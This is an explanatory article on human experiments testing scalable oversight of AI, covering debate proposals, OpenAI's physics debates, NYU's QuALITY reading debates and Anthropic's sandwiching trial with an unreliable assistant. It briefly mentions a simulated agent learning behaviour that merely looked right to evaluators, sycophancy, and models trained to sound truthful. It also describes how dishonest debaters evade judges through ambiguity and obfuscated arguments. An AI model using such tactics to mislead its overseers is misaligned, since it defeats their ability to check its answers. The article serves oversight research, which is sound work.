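# Human experiments on AI debate and sandwiching, from New York University to Anthropic

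## Why researchers test whether people can judge answers they cannot check

Scalable oversight means supervising an AI system reliably on tasks where it knows or can do more than its supervisor. Since 2022, researchers at New York University (NYU), the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere have studied it in experiments on people. In some experiments, called debates, two experts argue for opposing answers to a question and a less informed judge picks one. In others, non-experts question an unreliable AI assistant and try to work out what to believe. The experimenters know the correct answers and count how often the participants reach them. In a 2023 slide talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, who worked at both NYU and Anthropic, said the aim was to find a way to use language models to correctly answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer.

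### Training on human approval

The experiments respond to a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chat models. People score or rank a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and the chat model then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. This works well while the raters can recognise a good answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model merely to sound truthful. The paper describes sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with what they infer to be the user's opinions, as an early form of this problem.

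In *Writeup*, a February 2020 report on work at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues make the same point with a human expert. If a layperson hires a physicist and pays according to how good the answers look, the physicist has an incentive to give lazy and incorrect answers. Something similar had already happened with an AI agent in a three-dimensional simulator, which learned the wrong behaviour because that behaviour looked right in the flat video clip that the human evaluator saw.

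### The debate proposal

The best-known proposal for helping people judge answers they cannot check is *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written by three researchers at OpenAI. It starts from the observation that people can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block, and can at least judge others, such as a simulated robot's backflip. On harder tasks they can do neither, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the exchange naturally becomes a debate.

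In the simplest version of debate, two AI agents see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. Developers would train the agents by having them play this game against each other many times, much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play Go. After training, the agents can answer questions without debating.

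The paper's example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have chosen wrongly at two points in this exchange, but the debaters raised the passport issue, so the judge did not have to think of it or hear everything relevant about the two places. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both agents are strong and each picks its best move, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

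Complexity theory shows how far debate could reach in principle. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent may supply a hint x for H to check, the method covers questions of the form "is there an x for which H(q, x) accepts?", which make up the class NP. If a second agent may reply with any y, the first agent wins if it can find an x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every y. Each extra round adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". With polynomially many rounds, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

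Counting primes shows how debate works. Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number. The judge can catch a false total by doing some addition and checking whether that one number is prime, even though the full count would take too long for anyone to compute.

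Debate with human judges depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, an agent trained to win should learn to tell the truth as convincingly as it can, but if it fails, the same training rewards skilled deception. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. They worry, among other things, that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. Because a debate follows only one line of argument, a sound refutation may also depend on a premise that both agents accept but the judge does not.

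"AI Safety via Debate" reported one small test, on images of handwritten digits. AI systems in 2018 were weaker than people at most tasks, so instead of using debaters more capable than their judge, the researchers gave the debaters more information. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. The researchers also decided in advance which debater would lie, reasoning that if the honest side beats any liar, then honesty is the best strategy. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random to 88.9% in debate. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The result supports the logic of the game, but the judge was a neural network, so the test did not show whether people could judge such debates. The later NYU debates also gave the debaters a source the judge could not see and assigned one debater to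 lie.

### People in place of machines

In 2019, no model could argue well enough to test debate in ordinary language. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed using people instead, with two as debaters and a third as judge. The main uncertainty was about human reasoning, so these experiments could address it years before models could debate well enough.

Researchers expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who can follow an argument and give up a mistaken view would reach better answers than they could alone, but debaters would exploit a judge's strong biases and leave that judge with worse answers. There might be a threshold of judging ability between the two cases, and nobody knew whether people were above or below it.

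A useful test question is hard to find. The experimenters must know the answer, and the false answer must seem plausible to the judge. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check something, or the debate would be pointless. The complete proof must not fit inside the debate, or the honest debater could write it out. Tone of voice or slow replies must not give away the dishonest debater, because a machine might have no such tells.

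Irving and Askell's own trials show how easily these conditions fail. In one game, the debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, which is much easier when describing a real picture than when inventing one. In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater couldn't see the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. For the next debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest side. These were informal exercises among colleagues, which Irving and Askell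 say are not data, but they suggest that a small change in the rules can reverse the outcome.

The researchers worried most that debate would falsely appear to work. Human debaters may lie badly because they lack practice or dislike lying, and the honest side then wins for a reason that would not apply to a model trained to win.

### Physics puzzles and arguments nobody can fault

OpenAI ran a more sustained series of human debates in the second half of 2019. Barnes and colleagues took their questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose puzzles require a firm grasp of concepts but little calculation. In a typical puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. The team also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but preferred physics because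 judges had to reason with unfamiliar concepts, which seemed closer to the real problem. The team's target was for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

The early debates did not come near it. Online crowd workers hurried through the transcripts, so the team turned to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The results were still unreliable. Barnes and colleagues give no accuracy figures, but they report that dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the conversation away from the weak part of their case.

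The team responded by structuring the debates. Each debater made a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with just one disputed claim, until the judge had only a narrow point to decide. This exposed a new problem, which was that debaters could exploit ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't cause a spill. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would cause one, but that displacement doesn't increase. The debater could adopt whichever meaning was being challenged less. Barnes and colleagues' remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate, which has not seen the later arguments. Software is easy to copy, but with people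 the team had to approximate this, for instance by calling in a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds.

These repairs left one problem unsolved, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* in December 2020 and called obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater offers a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know that it contains an error, but neither knows where. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two situations apart.

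A debater can build such an argument for a false claim F by choosing a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserting both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of the two is false, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can split each assertion again in the same way, giving four claims, each with a one in four chance of being the single false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and any one the judge chooses to examine is almost certainly true. Barnes and Christiano found that they could build arguments like this for all the physics questions they had been studying.

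They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument. An expert's confidence often comes from long experience with similar problems, which the expert may be unable to turn into steps that a layperson can verify. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later presented protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even when the dishonest side may use exponentially many.

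This evidence is suggestive but limited. It comes from one team's debates in one subject, and Barnes and Christiano don't report how often the tactic succeeded. Judging by the discussion under their post, nobody had systematically shown the arguments to new experts to see whether they could find the flaws.

### Sandwiching

Debate is one of several proposals for scalable oversight, and comparing them requires a way to score them. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggested one in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra's example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which was trained on so much text about illnesses and remedies that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. By default, though, it would imitate a random internet user. The problem is how people who know less about medicine than the model can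 get its best advice, and how they can tell that they have succeeded.

Cotra's answer was to "sandwich" the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. The less capable group works with the model and tries to match the judgements of the more capable group. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes how this would work in medicine. Non-clinicians try to prompt or train a model to give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They might, for example, ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that the model gives consistently and on reasonable-sounding grounds. This could fail because the model has also memorised outdated and debunked research. Clinicians evaluate the result only at the end of a cycle, when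 they can expose mistakes that would otherwise come to light only through their consequences. The non-clinicians must work without expert help because people supervising a system that surpasses every expert will have no expert to ask.

A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that sandwiching would work, and compared it to a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve working with a lawyer who knows contract law. The commenter argued that people have faced this problem for centuries, yet an owner who also knows the law still usually gets a much better contract. Cotra conceded that sandwiching might be hard without new ideas, but thought that trying it could help produce them.

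Another commenter suggested that researchers don't need to recruit true novices and true experts. They can create an expertise gap by taking people who are able to do a task and denying them the time or facts they need. The expertise gap is whatever the judge lacks and the debaters or the model have.

### Questions that defeat skimming

*QuALITY*, a dataset from NYU (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), suited this approach well, although its creators built it to test how well language models understand long documents. It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts averaging roughly 5,000 words. About three quarters of the questions are about stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, and the rest are about magazine articles and other nonfiction. According to Bowman and colleagues, a fluent, college-educated adult can answer them after 15 to 30 minutes of reading.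 Without the text or the time to read it, the same adult has little basis for choosing an answer.

Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. A writer read a whole text and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. To test each question, five people got 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, then five seconds to choose an answer. Three to five others read the full text with no time limit. The researchers discarded any question that most untimed readers considered ambiguous or unanswerable. A question entered the hard subset, and its writer earned a bonus, if most timed readers answered it wrongly and the untimed readers agreed on a correct answer. The hard subset contains 3,360 questions, about half of the final collection.

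The bonus gave writers a reason to avoid questions that a keyword search could answer. It seems to have worked, at least against crude shortcuts, since choosing the option that shares the most words with the text gives only 26.6% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Pang and colleagues measured what careful readers can do by giving 367 questions to new annotators, three per question, with no time limit. The majority answer was correct for 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. The figure for hard questions is a useful reference point for the experiments on judges, because even people who have read the whole story disagree with the official answer on about one hard question in nine.

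A question that can't be answered by skimming may still need only part of the story. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that process long texts, reuses some of the Gutenberg questions and reports that extracting paragraphs was enough to solve most of them. It also reports that some questions had annotation errors and had to be corrected or deleted. Pang and colleagues' readers said that 81.3% of the hard questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context, but that only 26.1% needed a third of the text or more. A person with 40 seconds may never find the decisive paragraph, but a debater who has read the story can quote it. For this reason, Michael and colleagues used only hard questions that the untimed readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context.

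## Written arguments shown to readers short of time

In the NYU group's first debates on QuALITY, one writer argued for each answer, without rebuttals, and a judge with little time to read chose between the answers. Bowman (2022), in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, explained that the difference in reading time created the expertise gap, since the writers had read the story and the judges had not. The group hired people to write the arguments because language models still handled long texts poorly.

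### One argument for each answer

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time. A wrong option qualified as tempting if at least three of five hurried readers chose it, or if more than half of the careful readers picked it as the best distractor.

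The researchers hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing platform Upwork. Each writer read a story and argued for one assigned option per question in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. The writers did not learn which answers were officially correct until the judges had voted. Each time a judge chose their option, they earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was not, because a false answer is harder to defend. The published collection contains 2,944 arguments about 112 texts.

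The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had all passed a reading test. They could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer. Starting it revealed one of three sets of material:

- the story alone;
- the story and both writers' quotations, each of which the judge could click to jump to that place in the text;
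- the story, the quotations and both arguments.

Three people judged each question in each condition, and nobody judged the same question in more than one condition. They earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for each correct answer.

One question asked what clearly showed the humility of Si, a newly retired space pilot in the story *Spaceman on a Spree* (Reynolds, 1963). The correct answer was that he didn't realise he would be a celebrity at the Kudos Room, a smart bar. The wrong answer was his quaint behaviour at the banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the correct answer quoted Si's confusion when a woman at the bar recognised his space pin. The other writer quoted a line about how he would have preferred "something a bit more tangible" than a watch, and argued that he cared nothing for symbols of prestige. Both quoted the story accurately, but neither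 mentioned the other's evidence, so the judge had to notice without help that wanting a more useful present is not the same as being humble.

Parrish and colleagues plot the overall results without printing percentages, but an appendix gives judge accuracy for three groups of questions, divided by how the researchers chose the wrong option.

| Readers who found the wrong option tempting | Story alone | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
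|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The quotations raised accuracy by between 3.8 and 9.8 percentage points. Adding the arguments then lowered it by between 1.6 and 4.6 points. The paper gives no significance test for these differences and concludes only that the arguments had no clear effect. Even the highest accuracy was well below the roughly 90% that careful readers reach without a time limit.

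### Why quotations helped and arguments did not

The quotations probably helped judges find passages that they might have missed in 90 seconds. The median judge took 69 seconds with the story alone and 54 seconds with the quotations. The quotations could be selective but not invented, while one argument in every pair defended a false answer, and the judge did not know which.

Judges also had to divide their time between the arguments and the story. Two maximum-length arguments would take around 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, but the median judge spent only three seconds longer when shown arguments. Many judges must have skimmed the arguments, skipped them, or read them in place of the story. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, those who reported reading the quotations were significantly more accurate than those who did not, while reading the arguments made no significant difference.

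When judges saw arguments, each additional quotation made them 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose the option it supported, and every ten extra words of argument added about 1.2 points. Correct and incorrect arguments did not differ significantly in length, so a longer argument was not evidence that an answer was correct.

Seeing only the quotations was a demanding comparison condition, because the same two opposing writers had chosen them. Those judges already had much of what a debate provides, which is evidence selected by people who know the text and want to win. Judges who saw everything still did better than judges who had the story alone, by between 1.0 and 5.2 points. The experiment therefore suggests that judges benefited from the writers' selection of evidence but not from their reasoning about it.

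Judges in later studies also relied on quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used language models as debaters, 81% of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotes. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, also found that evidence was a key factor in people's judgements. Unlike the NYU study, it found explanations valuable when they accompanied the evidence.

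### Adding counter-arguments

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because they were independent of each other, and that pointing out the flaws in a misleading argument might help the judge. Their second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, October 2022), tested this by adding one round of replies to the existing arguments.

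They hired ten new writers, or twelve according to the paper's appendix. For each question, a writer read both original arguments and wrote a counter-argument to one of them, adding more quotations where useful. Writers earned a bonus for each judge they persuaded, which was 20 cents if they were supporting the correct answer and 75 cents otherwise.

The paper includes a full exchange about a story in which an alien ship has trapped a group of people, including a man named Kane. The question is whether the ship's main concern is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its master, which is the correct answer, or to bounty hunters who are after them.

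The writer defending the correct answer quoted the ship's warning that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. When Kane threatened to kill everyone, the ship agreed to return to the Moon, because it would have failed if the passengers died. The writer added that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The opposing writer used the same line about displeased masters, but claimed that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.

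In the second round, the writer on the bounty hunters' side called the first argument deceptive because it ignored the masters' ill intent, and quoted a line comparing the passengers to "rabbits in a snare". The opposing writer replied with the most useful evidence in the exchange, a passage in which the ship says that its masters "merely wish to question and examine" the passengers. The researchers had hoped that a second round would bring out this kind of evidence.

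Members of the research team checked the arguments written for four randomly chosen stories. They judged that 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for incorrect answers clearly responded to the opposing argument. They also rated the counter-arguments on a ten-point scale, where a low score meant that the rater could think of a much better one. The average was 7.9 for correct answers and 7.1 for incorrect ones. Careless writing is therefore unlikely to explain the results, although the raters were assessing material from their own study.

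The researchers also chose the judges more carefully. They hired 32 people through Upwork, favouring teachers, writers and lawyers, and ran a pilot. The pilot judges first answered with no time limit and without seeing the story, using either quotations alone or quotations and arguments. They answered again after the second round, and a third time after up to five minutes with the story. The first two steps resembled the hidden-text debates that the group ran later, but the paper doesn't report how accurate those answers were. The researchers used the pilot to set a time limit and to pick the 16 judges who did best once they could see the story.

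In the main experiment, these 16 judges had the story throughout. They answered each question twice, after the first round and again after the second, with up to five minutes each time. In the comparison condition, they saw the quotations without the arguments. The researchers left out a condition with the story alone because the first study had already shown that quotations helped.

### Paying judges to abstain

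The judges answered on a seven-position slider, with three degrees of confidence on either side and a middle position for abstaining. Under the first payment scheme, which the paper calls "simple", abstaining earned 15 cents. Moving the slider one notch earned 30 cents if the judge was right and cost 5 cents if not, while moving it all the way won or lost 60 cents. If *p* is the chance the judge is right, one notch earns 0.30*p* − 0.05(1 − *p*) dollars on average, which is more than 15 cents once *p* exceeds about 57%. Parrish and colleagues, who calculated the payoffs in steps of five percentage points, put the threshold at 60%.

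The judges were more confident than the researchers had expected. In a survey, several said they avoided abstaining because they disliked seeming indecisive or thought the task was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. The researchers then raised the payment for abstaining to 20 cents and made weak guesses riskier, so that answering paid better than abstaining only when a judge was more than about 71% confident, a threshold the researchers give as 75%. They also told the judges that it was far better to abstain than to be wrong, and that nobody would lose the job for abstaining often.

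| Payment scheme and material | Judgement | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, without arguments | First | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Simple, with arguments | First | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Simple, without arguments | Second | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Simple, with arguments and counter-arguments | Second | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Abstaining encouraged, without arguments | First | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
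| Abstaining encouraged, with arguments | First | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |
| Abstaining encouraged, without arguments | Second | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Abstaining encouraged, with arguments and counter-arguments | Second | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Under the simple scheme, judges who had read the whole exchange were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only quotations. Adding counter-arguments to the opening arguments did not help either. When the researchers encouraged abstaining, accuracy rose between the first and second judgements, but it rose by a similar amount without any arguments, so the counter-arguments probably did not cause the rise.

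Parrish and colleagues ran a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each judge's results across conditions. They tested the effects of whether the judge saw arguments, whether the judgement was the first or second, and which payment scheme applied. With abstentions removed, none of these factors had a significant effect on accuracy, alone or in combination. In a second analysis, which used all seven slider positions, only the payment scheme had a significant effect (F(1,12) = 13.2, p < 0.01).

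These tests could easily have missed a small effect. Judging by the 12 in that last result, the analysis included only 13 judges. The study gives good reason to doubt that the arguments helped a lot, but it can't rule out a gain or loss of a few points.

Encouraging judges to abstain made them more cautious whether or not they saw arguments. Abstentions roughly tripled, and the share of incorrect answers fell to between 13% and 14%. The apparent harm from arguments also disappeared. Excluding abstentions, second judgements under the simple scheme were 81% correct without arguments and 78% correct with them, while under the stricter scheme they were 83% correct in both conditions. Perhaps the arguments had pushed some unsure judges towards a wrong answer, and better pay for abstaining let them hold back. But the stricter scheme came later and brought new instructions, so practice may also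 have contributed.

In the comments on his post, Bowman wrote that debate fails gracefully when every outcome is either correct or a draw. This study's results did not meet that standard, because judges still chose the wrong answer on about one question in eight when abstaining paid well.

### Explaining the null results

The second study weakened the theory that judges had only needed to see a rebuttal. Experiments with language models as judges also weaken it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which covers code and logic tasks, reports that opening speeches alone worked as well as full debates.

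But a single reply tests only part of what debate is supposed to do. The new writers answered arguments that other people had finished months earlier and didn't have to defend. Michael and colleagues point out that debaters who may always face another round have a reason to avoid claims they can't defend. Neither 2022 study gave its writers that reason.

Mistrust does not fully explain why the arguments failed to help judges. In the survey after the first study, 21 of the 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them after being misled. This was a sensible reaction, since half of the arguments defended false answers, and Parrish and colleagues call it an unintended consequence of their design. But the 51 judges who said they used the arguments did no better than those who ignored them, which suggests that mistrust was not hiding a real benefit.

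Time pressure is also a weak explanation on its own. In a pilot for the first study, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference, and most judges in the main experiment answered before the 90-second limit. The second study allowed five minutes, chosen to leave enough time for both the arguments and the story, and still found no benefit. Low pay per question may have encouraged the crowd workers to hurry, but the Upwork judges had less reason to hurry.

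The judges' access to the story is a more convincing explanation. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges may have learned little from the arguments that they could not learn by skimming, and so had little reason to rely on them. They give the time limit as 90 seconds for both studies. Their case is stronger because the limit in the second study was actually five minutes, and because the judges chosen were those who had done best with the story in front of them. In the alien ship example, a judge could check the claim that the story never mentions bounty hunters by searching the page for the phrase. A judge without the story would have had to consider why the other side had not quoted a mention of them. The group did find a benefit in its 2023 debates, which hid the story from judges, but those judges could also ask questions and prolong the debate, so the comparison cannot isolate the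 effect of hiding the story.

Some of the questions may have been poorly suited to debate. When one answer was plainly false, writers on the honest side could point to facts, and their opponents had to lie or take quotations out of context. Other questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and Parrish and colleagues thought that both answers to these could be correct, though one was better or more complete. Beth Barnes, who had led OpenAI's physics debates, described a similar difficulty in a comment on Bowman's post. In earlier trials with short stories, debaters often could not say which words had convinced them that a story implied something, so they couldn't justify their reading to a judge. Barnes nevertheless guessed that the main limitation of the NYU experiment was its lack of depth.

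Paul Christiano, Barnes's co-author on the physics debates, strongly suspected that debates with more turns could handle these questions, and said that a failure would be significant news about debate or human reasoning. Bowman took the first result as only "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice, because a single round requires an extremely careful judge. After the second result, he was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task with such tight limits on time and discussion. The group began looking for other settings.

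## Non-experts answering hard questions with an unreliable chat assistant

While the NYU group was testing written debates, Bowman, on sabbatical from the university, led a simpler experiment at Anthropic with no debaters. Anthropic hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling startup, to chat with a single, often wrong AI assistant and decide for themselves what to believe. Bowman and colleagues published the results in November 2022 as a trial of Cotra's sandwiching proposal, which nobody had yet tested.

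### The inner and outer loops

The three parties are the same as in Cotra's proposal: non-experts, a more capable model, and experts who only evaluate the result. In this setting, Bowman and colleagues call a model misaligned if it is capable of a task but performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task. They count a model as capable if a modest effort, such as further training on some good examples, would make it perform well.

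In the inner loop, the non-experts repeatedly try to get good work out of the model and stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then compare the result with what the model achieves under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and send the non-experts through the inner loop again. They finish by judging whether any technique of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often such techniques fail and how much harm the failures would do. The researchers repeat this process to find a technique that works on the first attempt, when there is no outer loop to correct it.

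The 2022 experiment relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it or inspect its workings. Bowman and colleagues argue that success under this restriction is nearly as informative as success without it, since conversations that reliably end in correct answers could later serve as training data. They also used multiple-choice questions with existing answer keys, so they needed no experts. This saved a lot of work, but without experts using the same model, they could not measure the best performance that good supervision would have achieved. They tested plain conversation as an obvious starting point, not as a method they expected to rely on.

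### A chat window and a reset button

Five participants worked on each of two tasks. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams, many of which need specialised knowledge. The other group answered QuALITY questions about stories they had not read, with five minutes for each question. The NYU group's two-turn debates had the same time limit, but here participants chose among all four of the original answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

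Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 with no outside help. Because the assisted questions came first, any benefit from practice would have raised the unassisted scores and made the assistant look less useful.

The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. For QuALITY, the interface gave it the whole story at the start of the conversation. It did not automatically receive the question, so participants had to decide what to ask. A reset button cleared the model's memory but left the earlier conversation on the participant's screen. This helped because the assistant tended not to contradict itself, so an early mistake could affect the rest of the conversation.

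The QuALITY instructions told participants that they would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right if they just asked the assistant for the answer, and that the researchers wanted to see whether people could reach 80% or 90%. Participants chose an answer and one of five confidence levels, from 25% (a guess) to certainty. The interface then showed them the correct answer. Surge paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for accuracy.

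| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, pooled vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 written-out lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, pooled vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The human figures come from four participants per task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group. The pooled vote multiplies the probabilities that the four participants gave to each answer and picks the highest product, so someone who is only guessing has no influence. Pang and colleagues measured the expert figure for QuALITY with untimed readers, while the expert figure for MMLU is only a guess by the benchmark's creators at how a committee of experts would do.

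With the assistant, the average participant gained 18 percentage points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, and beat the model's best score by about ten points on both. All eight participants scored above 71%. With only 100 questions, chance could shift a pooled score of 78% by about eight points in either direction, which is too little to explain these gains.

Pooling answers added nine points to the assisted score on QuALITY but fewer than three on MMLU. Without the assistant, pooling had added almost nine points on MMLU. A likely explanation is that people working alone had different gaps in their knowledge, whereas people consulting the same model picked up the same false facts, which a vote couldn't correct.

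### Tactics that worked, and a confident mistake

The participants wrote pages of notes about their methods. On MMLU they learned to trust the assistant's statements of fact and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They found it useful to ask for facts and definitions before revealing the whole question, which kept the conversation from settling early on a plausible wrong answer. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions, so that inconsistent replies would expose the model's uncertainty.

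In one question, a deed allowed buyers of farmland to divide it only into lots of at least two acres, for single-family houses. The participant described the deed and asked what such a condition was called. The assistant's answer, "restrictive covenant", was not among the options. The participant reset the conversation, asked for definitions of several of the options, and then asked which one fitted a limit on lot size. After another reset, the participant gave the assistant the full scenario and all four options. Both approaches produced the answer "negative covenant", which was correct.

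On QuALITY, participants mostly used the assistant to find evidence. They asked for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the story to check that it was real. Even a paraphrase often included a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for. This worked better for questions of fact than for questions of interpretation, where the assistant tended to invent details. Questions of interpretation had caused similar trouble in the NYU debates.

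Participants could also reach the right answer from a conversation full of errors. One question asked what consequences Dennis, a space patrol officer, faced for a night in a pleasure palace, and the answer options combined several misfortunes. The participant asked about each misfortune in turn. When asked whether anyone had mugged Dennis, the assistant said yes and then described a space battle. The participant evidently noticed that the battle didn't answer the question, and correctly chose the option in which Dennis was disciplined and lost his girlfriend.

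The same tactics could also fail. An MMLU question asked which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. In three separate conversations, a participant asked the assistant to describe the experiment, whether laissez-faire leadership had produced the most work, and whether authoritarian leadership had. The assistant rejected both and praised democratic or participative leadership. The participant chose "democratic", which was wrong. The replies disagreed about which style was worst, which was a warning sign. One ranked laissez-faire leadership last and another called authoritarian leadership the least effective. But all three favoured the same kind of leader, so someone who didn't know the experiment had little reason to object. Resetting a model exposes answers that vary, but not a false answer that it repeats every time.

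Such mistakes were fairly common even when participants felt sure. On MMLU, the assistant raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, above their accuracy of 75%. The pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and almost one in five of those answers were wrong. On QuALITY, where people could check claims against the story, it reached that level on 89 questions, and about one in eight of those answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

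### How much of the gain came from good judgement

The two excluded participants had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help, well above the other participants and the model. Bowman and colleagues could not rule out cheating, but thought the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. There was a reason to exclude them, since a person who knows more than the model cannot stand in for a non-expert. Including them would raise the unassisted averages to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY, still far below the assisted averages. But the exclusion removed the people the assistant was least likely to help, and the paper does not give their assisted scores.

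Revealing the answers seems to have taught participants little about the subject matter, since their assisted accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the work. The more serious problem is that the feedback showed them which tactics to trust. People supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer would have to work that out without an answer key, and sandwiching is supposed to test whether they can.

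Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Confirmation bias* that participants may have succeeded simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. The researchers reanalysed the original data and found that longer conversations went with worse results on MMLU. Participants took an average of 4.5 turns on questions they answered correctly and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they were less likely to be right if they had used the reset button. Unpublished data from a replication showed the same pattern.

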